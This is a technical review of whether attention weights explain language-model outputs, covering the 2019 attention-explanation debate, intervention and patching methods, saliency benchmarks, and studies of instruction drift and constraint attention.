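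Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. They measured how well each method ranked the answer's tokens above the rest of the passage, on a scale where 1 is perfect. MACS scored 0.601, rollout scored 0.147, and a random baseline scored 0.113. AttnLRP, a more complex method based on gradients, scored 0.565.

These scores come from whichever decoding step gave each method its best result. Finding that step requires knowing the right answer, so a researcher trying to explain an answer without knowing the right one couldn't choose it the same way. In about 98% of cases, the best step for MACS came before the model began writing the answer's tokens, so attention had apparently moved to the relevant words early.

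A second test avoids this problem by averaging each token's scores over all steps. Lan and colleagues blocked up to 20% of the input tokens, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and compared how much each order damaged the output. The difference was 0.315 for MACS, 0.323 for AttnLRP and 0.082 for rollout.

They blame rollout's poor results on the many weak signals it adds up, but the drift to the first token may be a better explanation. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that in models like Llama, which has a causal mask and 32 layers, rollout with equal residual weight was nearly as far from measured influence as rollout without any residual path.

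Replacing the maximum over heads with the mean lowered MACS's score only from 0.601 to 0.570, so the maximum wasn't the main reason for its success. Removing the added 0.2 lowered the score to 0.546. Spreading out the attention on generated tokens made no difference in these short answers.

### Is token identity lost?

MACS assumes that position 5 still represents the fifth token in layer 32. *LLMs Explain't* rejects that assumption. It tracked the residual stream through the layers and found that each vector soon became a mixture of several positions. By the middle layers, each vector was much less similar to its token's original embedding, though the paper gives no figures. It concludes that relations between words can't be read from deep attention maps.

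A drop in cosine similarity, the usual measure, is limited evidence that a token's original embedding has been lost or mixed with information from other tokens. The similarity falls whenever a layer adds something new, even if nothing is removed. If an embedding has length 1 and the layers add perpendicular vectors with a combined length of 3, the similarity falls to 0.32, although the original embedding is still fully present. The feed-forward networks alone could cause such a drop, and they don't move information between tokens.

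Direct tests suggest that a token's identity often survives through successive layers. In the ALTI paper, Ferrando and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Brunner and colleagues, who found heavy mixing but could still use a learned linear map to recover the original token from inner layers with high accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a similar result for translation models. This may be partly because attention changes each vector only modestly compared with what the residual path preserves.

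But a head that attends to a position isn't necessarily using the token there, even if that token is recoverable. A head that attends to "is" could be using that word or information that an earlier head copied there from "France". So the objection to treating a deep-layer attention weight as a link between two words still holds, even if the stronger claim that token identity disappears is doubtful.

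The mixing of tokens across layers affects the methods differently. A plain mean, MACS and the Logit method all credit each position's attention to the token that started there, whereas Rollout, ALTI and ALTI-Logit are designed to track the mixing. Their weakness, which *LLMs Explain't* also raises, is instead that the feed-forward networks and normalisation between attention layers are not linear. A feed-forward network could use "capital" and "France" together to produce something that neither word would produce alone, and no set of fractions would divide that result correctly between them. A method like AT2, which learns its head weights from the effects of removing text, needs only a stable relation between attention to a position and the effect of removing the text there, even if the position no longer mainly represents its original token.

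*LLMs Explain't* also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, but the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. This fits the work of Herasimchyk and colleagues, whose ALiBi profiles matched measured influence without using any content, though the two works share an author. Some of what looks like grammar in a heat map may come from the mask and the positional encoding. Researchers can check this by making the same map for a shuffled version of the text and keeping only the patterns that are missing from the shuffled map.

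## Testing attention against its effect on the output

An attention pattern that depends on a text's content may still have no effect on the output. Researchers test for an effect by changing a token, an attention weight or a head's output and measuring how the prediction changes. They have disagreed since 2019 about how to run these tests and what the results mean.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested models much simpler than today's. In these models, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors with one set of weights, and a final layer turns the average into one prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

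"Attention Is Not Explanation" first compared the ranking of each text's words by attention with rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out, which deletes each word in turn. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For IMDB film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. For questions about CNN articles, the figures were 0.20 and 0.16. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

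The BiLSTM seems to be part of the problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, the τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 for the film reviews. A BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer, so the weight on one word may reflect information from another, as can happen in the deeper layers of a transformer.

Jain and Wallace next kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found some. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They concluded that the original heat map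 couldn't show that "waste" was responsible for the prediction.

Such alternatives are easy to construct when several vectors contain the same information. Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the negative signal to both "waste" and "was", so that either word would contribute −4 to the score at a weight of 1, and the other words contribute nothing. Moving a weight of 0.9 from "waste" to "was" leaves the score at −3.6.

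Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the output, whatever those vectors contain. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as star ratings. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4.

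They also removed items in order of attention until the model's decision changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models whose vectors mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for over half the test texts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but not the experiments with replacement weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned with the rest of the network. But Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, so there might be no single model that would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

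"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. With equal weights on every word, the F1 score (1 is perfect) for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task couldn't settle the dispute. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper also compared eight copies of each model, trained from different random starting points. For notes without a diabetes diagnosis, the copies already attended to quite different words, which makes the alternative attention weights for those notes less surprising.

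Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make similar predictions to the original while attending as differently as possible. These models' attention weights differed less from the original's than the weights Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. To test whether the attention weights were useful, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

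| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they contain some information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on every task except anaemia, where they worked equally well. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that training can produce models whose real attention misleads people, but not that ordinary training does so.

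### What applies to generated answers

All these models made a single prediction from a single set of attention weights. Jain and Wallace explicitly left out tasks such as translation, where a model generates a sequence. Their correlations therefore don't measure how well attention tracks influence on the output in a language model, which has a separate row of attention weights for every step, layer and head.

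The replacement-weight results may depend even more on the task. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and a positive-or-negative classifier reduces each review to one number, so many sets of weights can give the same result. A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which probably leaves fewer alternatives at a single attention layer. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training models to use different attention weights worked for classification but failed for question answering and inference. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues' survey of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, also describes evidence that the answer differs between classifying one text and tasks such as translation.

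On the other hand, a language model has many more layers and heads that could make up for a change in one of them. The 2019 experiments can't show which effect is stronger, but their lessons about method still apply, especially the need for baselines and the problem of putting a model into a state it would never reach on its own.

### How interventions can mislead

Deleting a token can make the text unnatural. If deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" makes "Paris" less probable, part of the drop may come from the broken grammar. The deletion also moves every later token one position earlier. Replacing "France" with "Italy" avoids both problems, but it measures the difference between the two countries rather than the effect of naming a country at all.

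Blocking attention to a token leaves the text intact. The researcher sets the token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero and divides the remaining weights by 1 − a, where a is the token's original weight. Blocking a token with a weight of 0.05 raises the other weights by about 5%, but blocking an attention sink with a weight of 0.8 makes them five times as large, which could damage the output even if the sink contains nothing useful. Information from the blocked token can still reach the output through other tokens that attended to it earlier, as the experiments with images showed.

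Patching replaces a head's output with zero, an average or its output from another run. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) summarises known problems with this method. The result can depend on how the researchers altered the prompt, where they patched and how they measured the effect. A patch can also change the model's output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

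Other parts of the model may compensate for any of these changes. If another head takes over from a blocked one, the measured effect understates the blocked head's contribution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes two ways of handling this when removing tokens. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention for the altered text, so the effect includes any compensation. With fixed routing, the model keeps the attention weights from the original run, so the effect comes mainly from the missing content. But fixed routing combines old weights with new vectors, which the model would never do by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised much the same objection in 2019.

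### Effects on one token and on a whole answer

An intervention during a replay changes the probability of each saved token. Adding up the changes in log-probability gives the effect on the saved answer. Researchers have to let the model generate again to find out whether it would have given a different answer.

The probability of the original answer and the meaning of a newly generated one can change by very different amounts. If blocking a prompt word makes each of the original answer's 300 tokens 1% less probable, that exact answer becomes about 20 times less probable, but a newly generated answer may have the same meaning. A small change in probability at one step can also lead the model to sample "not", which changes the rest of the answer.

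Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied both kinds of effect in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These models write much more when their reasoning about a maths problem begins with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it begins with "First" or "To". The researchers replaced this first token, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. On the GSM8K problems, replacing an opening associated with longer reasoning with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%, so the edit hadn't simply broken the reasoning.

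Liu and colleagues measured the first token's effect on each later position by comparing the next-token probabilities when the first token was "First" and when it was "Okay", with the text in between held fixed. The 10% of positions with the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence. Within an answer, the rank correlation between a position's divergence and its attention to the first token averaged 0.32 to 0.40, depending on the model and task.

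Attention and sensitivity can both change over the course of an answer, so they could be correlated even if they were not otherwise related. After the researchers removed linear trends with position, the correlation was still 0.25 to 0.38. A linear adjustment may miss some of the curved decline that dilution causes, but position doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation. Attention is still a weak guide to sensitivity, since even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ranks.

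Liu and colleagues then blocked attention to the first token at the sensitive positions, in every layer and head, while the model generated freely. This shrank the difference in length between reasoning that began with "First" and reasoning that began with "Okay" by 51% to 96%. Blocking every third position shrank the difference less, even though it covered 33% of positions, compared with 0.6% to 23% for the targeted blocking.

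Access to the first token at those positions therefore helps sustain the token's effect on length. But the researchers chose the positions by sensitivity rather than attention, so the result doesn't show that selecting for high attention would have identified them. It also can't support a claim about a particular layer or head, because the researchers blocked access in all layers and heads.

### Matching the intervention to the claim

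An intervention tests a claim only if it covers the same steps and layers.

| Claim | Matching intervention |
|---|---|
| "France" affected the answer somehow | Remove it from the prompt, or block it in all layers throughout |
| The model read "France" while writing "Paris" | Block it only at the step that predicts "Paris" |
| Certain heads in layer 20 read it at that step | Block it only for those heads at that step |

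Removing "France" would probably have a large effect, but that would be compatible with all three claims. A word can also matter even if blocking a few heads at one step has no effect.

In *Counting on Thinking*, where models decide which of two letters appeared more often, Xue and colleagues compared attention at one step with influence through all of them. They measured influence with a regression:

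y = b + w(1)·x(1) + … + w(T)·x(T)

Here y is the model's final preference for one target letter over the other, and x(i) is 1 or −1 if the letter at position i is one of the targets and 0 otherwise. The coefficient w(i) measures how much a target letter at position i changes the final preference. A model that counted perfectly would have equal coefficients at all positions.

When models answered directly, the last letters had far more influence than the rest. When they reasoned first, the coefficients were nearly equal, but the final query still attended mainly to the first and last letters. The middle letters probably influenced the answer through earlier steps, when the models recounted them and wrote down totals that the final query could attend to. Attention at the last step can't show this indirect influence, so the mismatch isn't good evidence that attention has little to do with influence.

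Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, found a similar problem with patching one place at a time. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve simple maths problems with and without written reasoning. They then inserted head outputs from each token of the reasoning into the run without reasoning, just after "The answer is". Patching one head at a time didn't meaningfully shift the output. Patching a selected set of heads together moved it towards the output of the run with reasoning, whereas inserting random activations didn't.

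Testing heads one at a time could therefore have missed an effect that depends on several heads together. Patching them jointly still changes only the position where the answer begins, so it can show that the heads carry information useful for the answer, but not how they affected the reasoning as the model wrote it.

### Finding relevant text among distractors

Researchers can also test attention scores on prompts where they already know which text matters. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They compared seven saliency methods, which score input tokens by importance. These included rollout and AT2, which learns a coefficient for each head. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the question and the sentence with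 the password.

Every method gave most of its score to irrelevant text, and the hit ratio fell as the text grew. With Mistral-7B and 10,000 tokens of text, AT2 had the highest hit ratio of the existing methods, at 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a collapse in accuracy.

However, part of the fall comes from the same dilution that affects attention shares. The table corrects for this for Mistral-7B by dividing by the hit ratio that equal scores on all tokens would give. It also includes ABO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose.

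| Tokens | Equal scores | AT2 | ABO | AT2 ÷ equal | ABO ÷ equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2% | 20.4% | 45.3% | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 3,000 | 2.4% | 14.4% | 27.8% | 6.0 | 11.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 10.0% | 18.9% | 7.0 | 13.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 15.4% | 7.8 | 21.4 |

AT2's lead over equal scores was larger on longer texts. The gradient methods did only slightly better than equal scores, and one did worse than equal scores with Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens. So a heat map of a long prompt may put most of its shading on irrelevant text and still rank the relevant tokens fairly high. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B, deleting the half of the tokens that AT2 ranked lowest left question-answering accuracy at 81.2%, compared with 45.5% for the equal-score baseline.

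ABO adds a learned bias to each token's attention score, shared by all layers and heads, and looks for biases that make the output more probable. It therefore measures how the output would respond to more attention on a token, rather than how much attention the token received. The hit ratio is also limited, because it assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence. That assumption is reasonable for a password but would be much harder to justify for a summary or an argument.

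### Keeping the amount of text equal

A comparison of scoring methods can be unfair if the methods keep different amounts of text. Huang and Chan found this problem in an existing test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. In their test on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, attention scores kept an average of 17 words and random scores kept 80. Random scores got the higher result, 0.132 compared with 0.052 for attention, presumably because the model had more of the review to read.

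To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each score s to a power α, chosen so that the m scores of a text average a target π:

[s(1)^α + … + s(m)^α] / m = π

All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens, and their rankings don't change. The researchers repeat the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results. For longer generated answers, they measure the effect at every fifth token rather than only at the first.

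The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets, with attention taken from the last layer. When the test kept high-scoring tokens, attention averaged 0.493 for one model and 0.461 for the other. Random token scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365, and the best methods averaged 0.505 and 0.467. When the test removed high-scoring tokens, attention averaged 0.768 and 0.507, about the same as random token scores (0.779 and 0.499).

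Last-layer attention did nearly as well as any method at finding tokens that preserve the output, but removing those tokens did no more damage than removing random ones, possibly because the remaining tokens contained the same information. Another layer might give different results. The test also sets the embeddings of removed tokens to zero, so the inputs are still unnatural even though the same amount is removed for each method.

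### Testing what a head does

Claims about what a head does need more than one kind of evidence. Quirke separates four questions about a head:

1. Does removing it damage the behaviour?
2. Can a simple classifier read information about the task from its output?
3. Does restoring its original output repair the damage in the same prompt?
4. Does moving its output to another prompt carry the same computation over?

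In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added and subtracted clock times. Removing five selected heads made the correct answer about 6.5 times less probable, while the largest effect on other kinds of task was a factor of 1.6. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions undid 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions undid only 6%. This looks like good evidence that the head reads from the prompt which operation to perform.

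Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head was evidently transferring something broader than "add". This is perhaps not surprising, because the head is in the first layer, where it can read only token embeddings.

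None of the heads that Quirke tested this way cleanly transferred a computation. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so other heads may still do so. The same kind of intervention worked for some internal states already known to be transferable, so the negative results are less likely to be due to a simple failure of the method. A head can therefore be necessary for a task without containing a transferable instruction to perform it.

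### A checking procedure

Suppose a model has summarised 200 reports in about 300 tokens each, and every summary quotes a figure from its report. A researcher suspects that a few heads read the figure from the report at the moment the model writes it. The claim could be tested as follows:

1. Replay each saved summary, record the attention rows for all steps and compare the token probabilities with those logged during generation. For each token of the figure, use the row that predicts it.
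2. Plot attention to the figure in the report by step and layer before averaging anything. Align the summaries at the point where the model writes the figure. A rise at that point supports the claim better than a high share throughout.
3. Report the results with and without attention sinks, and state whether the rescaling came before or after averaging over heads.
4. Choose the heads on 100 of the reports and measure their attention on the other 100.
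5. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole reports, with all the steps of each summary kept together.
6. Block the chosen heads from reading the figure in the report, only at the steps that write it, and measure the effect.

In the fourth step, held-out data matters more than when choosing a layer, because there are many more heads. If 1,024 independent heads had no effect, the highest estimated effect would still typically be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. Xue and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing their conversations into two halves. In one half, they ranked the heads from five layers by attention to the letters and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of that attention. They measured those heads in the other half, then swapped the halves. But they ranked the heads using only trials with reasoning, so they could have missed heads that matter only for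 direct answers.

Resampling by report matters because steps within a summary aren't independent. The 200 summaries contain 60,000 steps. If every pair of steps in the same summary has a correlation of 0.1, an average over all the steps is only as precise as one from about 1,940 independent steps. Treating every step as independent would make the error bars five to six times too small. Liu and colleagues resampled whole questions for this reason. Xue and colleagues resampled whole conversations when a conversation contained ten games, since each game could affect the next.

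The intervention also needs controls, such as blocking the same number of other heads, blocking the chosen heads at other steps, and blocking attention to a different figure in the report that gets similar attention. It makes sense to measure the probability of the saved figure first, then let the model continue and check whether the new summary contains the wrong figure. If only the chosen heads at the chosen steps have a large effect, the claim is well supported. If blocking them has no effect, the researcher should block more heads and earlier steps before rejecting the claim, because another head may have taken over or the figure may already have reached the summary by another route.

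## Claims about model behaviour that depend on the measurement

Researchers have used attention weights to support claims that models drift from their instructions, attend too much to constraints, prioritise emotional content, and make unsupported statements when they attend too little to a supplied text. The studies behind these claims measured attention in very different ways.

| Claim | Steps | Layers and heads | Allowance for length |
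|---|---|---|---|
| Models drift from instructions because attention to them decays (2024 study) | All steps of 12 conversations | One head in layer 24 | None |
| The same claim (2026 study) | Every second token, up to 120 | All heads in the last layer | None |
| Models fail when they attend too much to constraints | All steps | All heads in the last four layers | Divides by the constraints' share of the tokens |
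| Models prioritise emotional content | All steps, up to 50 tokens | All heads in all layers | Compares averages per token |
| Low attention to a supplied text signals unsupported statements | All steps of a passage | Every head separately | Compares averages per token |

### Instruction drift and attention decay

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, such as "Always reply in French". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how long chatbots follow these instructions in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the reply with a short program, for instance by the probability that it was in French. Across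 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other chatbot's.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues measured the system prompt's attention share in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, using the 11th head of layer 24. The share stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Dilution alone would have lowered it within each reply too, so it can't fully explain this head's behaviour. They suggest a geometric reason, based on a simplified transformer in which the vectors of the model's own text stay in roughly the same narrow cone as those of the system prompt, whereas text from another speaker can widen the cone.

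Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that attention and adherence decline together. They also measured the two declines in different models, and the attention figures cover one head out of 1,024.

An instruction's share of attention can also fall even as it gets more attention relative to a uniform spread. For example, if a 100-token instruction gets 0.20 of the attention when there are 200 tokens to attend to, and 0.08 when there are 1,000, its share rises from 0.4 to 0.8 times what uniform attention would give it.

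| Tokens in the row | Instruction's share | Share under uniform attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 |

The instruction's share of attention falls by 60%, but relative to uniform attention it doubles. The average token outside the instruction has four times the weight of the average instruction token at first, but only 1.3 times later. One researcher could report that attention to the instruction is falling, and another that it is rising.

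If the value vectors are similar in size, the share is a better guide than the ratio to how much the instruction contributes to the head's output. The ratio better shows whether the queries have come to match the instruction less closely. The decline in the share can still matter after dividing by length, because an instruction could lose its effect through dilution alone.

### A fatigue index based on the last layer

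Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, use attention decay as a warning sign that an answer is getting worse. "Cognitive fatigue" is their analogy for a gradual loss of quality during generation. They measure it with a Fatigue Index:

0.40 · (1 − A) + 0.35 · E + 0.25 · D

A is the share of attention on the first 64 prompt tokens, averaged over the last layer's heads. E measures how far the model's uncertainty about the next token lies outside a normal range, and D measures how far its final hidden vector has moved since the end of the prompt.

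Dilution raises this index even if a model's preferences don't change. With uniform attention, the first 64 tokens of a 192-token context would get 33% of the attention at the start and 21% after 120 generated tokens, which would add 0.05 to the index. In a 1,446-token context, they would get only 4.4% even at the start. Marwah and colleagues found near-zero attention to the prompt in contexts of that length and interpret it as an early collapse, but dilution would also produce a large gap between the two lengths.

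The last layer may also be a poor choice because attention to a prompt can peak in a much earlier layer, as it did in Aleksandrov and colleagues' test of prompt tuning. The 64 tokens include the first token, so a change in the attention sink would look like a change in attention to the instructions.

Marwah and colleagues mainly tested whether the index detects repetitive text. On HotpotQA questions, it identified the most repetitive quarter of answers with an AUROC of 97.6 (50 is chance). Uncertainty alone scored 95.4 and attention alone 30.7. If they treated low attention as the warning sign, as the index does, the below-chance score means that the most repetitive answers tended to have more attention on the prompt than the others.

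They still give attention the largest weight in the index, because they expect it to reflect instruction following rather than repetition. They didn't test this or change any attention weights to see the effect, and they describe the index as correlational.

### How fast a prompt's trace fades

Xiang's comparison of the same texts after different prompts also shows how long a prompt affects the model's internal state, rather than how much attention it gets. Xiang found that the part of the difference in residual vectors that was consistent across texts shrank roughly as

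t^(−α)

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. With α = 1, the difference halves each time the distance doubles, roughly as dilution alone would halve the prompt's attention share.

| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Deepest layer measured, untrained | Deepest layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
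| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

A prompt's trace fades faster in trained models than in untrained ones. At these rates, a 64-fold increase in distance would shrink the trace in the deepest layer of Pythia-160m to 22% of its original size in the untrained model and to 6% in the trained one. The size of the change to the prompt made almost no difference to α, which in the trained model was 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences.

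Fast forgetting may have been sensible here, because the shared texts were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts. This reason doesn't apply to an instruction that is still in force, and none of the models in the table was trained to follow instructions.

A later token's query can attend to the prompt directly, or it can get information about the prompt from the text in between, by relay. Late in the text, from layer 2 onwards, relay made up 73% to 97% of the squared difference in untrained Pythia-160m and 41% to 56% after training. In the deeper layers of the trained model, the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other, so neither part's decay rate explained the decay rate of the total.

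Attention to the prompt predicted α only around training steps 512 to 1,000 out of 143,000, and weighting it by the value vectors didn't help. Earlier in training, it did not capture the relayed information, and later, much of it went to sinks, such as the first token and punctuation, which carried no information about the prompt's content. A plot of attention to an instruction could therefore decline at a very different rate from the instruction's effect on the model.

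### Does extra attention prevent drift?

Xiang also tested what happens when the prompt gets more attention. This intervention adds a bonus to the score of nearly every prompt token:

s · log(N / P)

N is the number of tokens so far, P is the length of the prompt and s sets the strength. With s = 1, the bonus roughly cancels dilution in a head with uniform attention. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the shared text. The table shows α in the deepest measured layer of trained Pythia-160m and the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

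| Strength s | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting attention to the prompt preserved the prompt's trace much better than the placebo did, so that attention matters. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting, but the experiment doesn't show that dilution is the cause. A bonus that grows with the text could also offset a decline caused by something else, such as queries becoming less aligned with the prompt's keys.

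Li and colleagues tested how increasing attention to the system prompt affects behaviour. Their method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1 in every head, then rescales the other weights so that all the weights still sum to 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.08 becomes 0.28. This made LLaMA2-chat-70B follow its system prompt better, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax worked at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt during the conversation.

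Split-softmax did better than repetition early in conversations but worse later. This counts slightly against the decay explanation, because a lack of attention should do the most harm late in a conversation, when the attention share is lowest.

Xiang's tests on chat models raise a similar doubt. When told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote entirely in French in 31% of samples without a bonus and in 94% with a bonus of s = 0.5. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the bonus raised the figure from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but a constant bonus of the same average size worked equally well. If the decline over time were the main problem, a bonus that grows over time should work better than a constant one.

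Without a bonus, 78% of eight-turn conversations with an English-speaking user stayed in French. The growing bonus raised this to 84% or 91%, depending on its strength, and the constant one to 84% or 88%. There were only 32 conversations per setting, so even the largest gain is about four conversations. In single long answers, extra attention also made the 1.5-billion model start writing about the instruction itself more often, as a side effect.

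Extra attention to an instruction can therefore improve adherence, but it is still unclear whether the decay in attention causes the drift. A more direct test would lower the system prompt's share of attention in the first round to its eighth-round level and check whether the model immediately starts to break the instruction.

Some instructions may also keep working without much attention. Xiang let models continue freely from prompts in different languages and trained a simple classifier on the resulting text. About 500 tokens in, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with over 80% accuracy, although the prompt's trace in the internal state had faded in the experiments with shared text. Once a model has begun to write in French, its own words make more French likely. The model's earlier output doesn't reinforce an instruction such as "end with a one-line summary" in this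 way, so low attention to that instruction is probably more of a concern.

### Attention to constraints

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, suggest nearly the opposite, that models can fail because they attend too much to their instructions. They took problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its correct answer, such as its length, method or keywords, into constraints. They then added five of these constraints to the prompt and ran the model again.

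The models often failed problems they had already solved when the researchers added constraints that their first answers had met. Averaged over maths, question answering and code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of its problems again and GLM-Z1-32B only 64.9%. Longer prompts explain only part of these failures. On maths, Qwen2.5-7B kept 86.5% of its correct answers when the researchers added constraints, and 92.7% when they reworded the problem to the same length without adding constraints.

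Neglecting the constraints doesn't seem to be the main reason models fail. In a maths test with 1 to 16 required keywords, models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

Qi and colleagues therefore measured attention to the constraints with a constraint attention score. At each step, for each head in the last four layers, they do the following:

1. Find the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least half of the attention.
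2. Calculate what fraction of this set belongs to the constraints.
3. Divide by the constraints' fraction of all tokens so far.

They then average over heads and layers. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are as common in the high-attention set as in the whole text. On maths problems, across seven models, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps. Scores rose during both kinds of answer, but much more steeply towards the end of failed ones.

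The rise depends partly on the division in the third step. If constraints stay at 20% of the high-attention set while their fraction of the text falls from 50% to 10%, the score rises from 0.4 to 2. In the 100-token instruction example, the same kind of correction turned a falling share into a rising ratio. A model's attention to its instructions could therefore seem to fall by Li and colleagues' measure and rise by Qi and colleagues' within a single answer.

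The high-attention set is also sensitive to attention sinks. Suppose constraints are 10% of the text and one constraint token has a weight of 0.05. If the sink has a weight of 0.60, it fills the set by itself and the head scores 0. If the sink's weight falls to 0.45 and the constraint token has the next highest weight, the set contains both tokens and the head scores 5, even though the constraint token's weight is the same. Reporting the constraints' summed weight, with and without the sink, would show whether attention to them had changed.

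These effects could make failed answers score differently from successful ones if the two groups differ in length or in how strongly heads use the sink. Causation could also run the other way if models return to the constraints more often when they struggle with a problem. Some failures, especially from reasoning models, were correct solutions in the wrong format, and the score doesn't distinguish these from reasoning errors.

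Qi and colleagues' intervention, adding constraints to the prompt, shows that constraints can reduce accuracy. It doesn't show that attention is the reason, because they didn't change the attention weights. Split-softmax forces extra attention onto the system prompt, and the lower MMLU scores under it offer some indirect evidence that attention is involved. But changing every head at once may damage a model for other reasons. A more informative test would be to reduce attention to the constraints late in failed answers and compare the effect with that of the same reduction on other parts of the prompt.

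### Attention to emotional words

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) asked whether a model prioritises emotional content when it replies to someone. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 200 short replies to messages about experiences such as a frightening noise at night or a forgotten birthday, and averaged attention over all steps, layers and heads.

| Part of the text | Share of attention |
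|---|---|
| System prompt and chat formatting | 44.7% |
| First token | 34.8% |
| Reply so far | 14.7% |
| User's message | 5.8% |

Within the message, emotional tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others. The researchers conclude that the model continues to prioritise emotional content while it writes.

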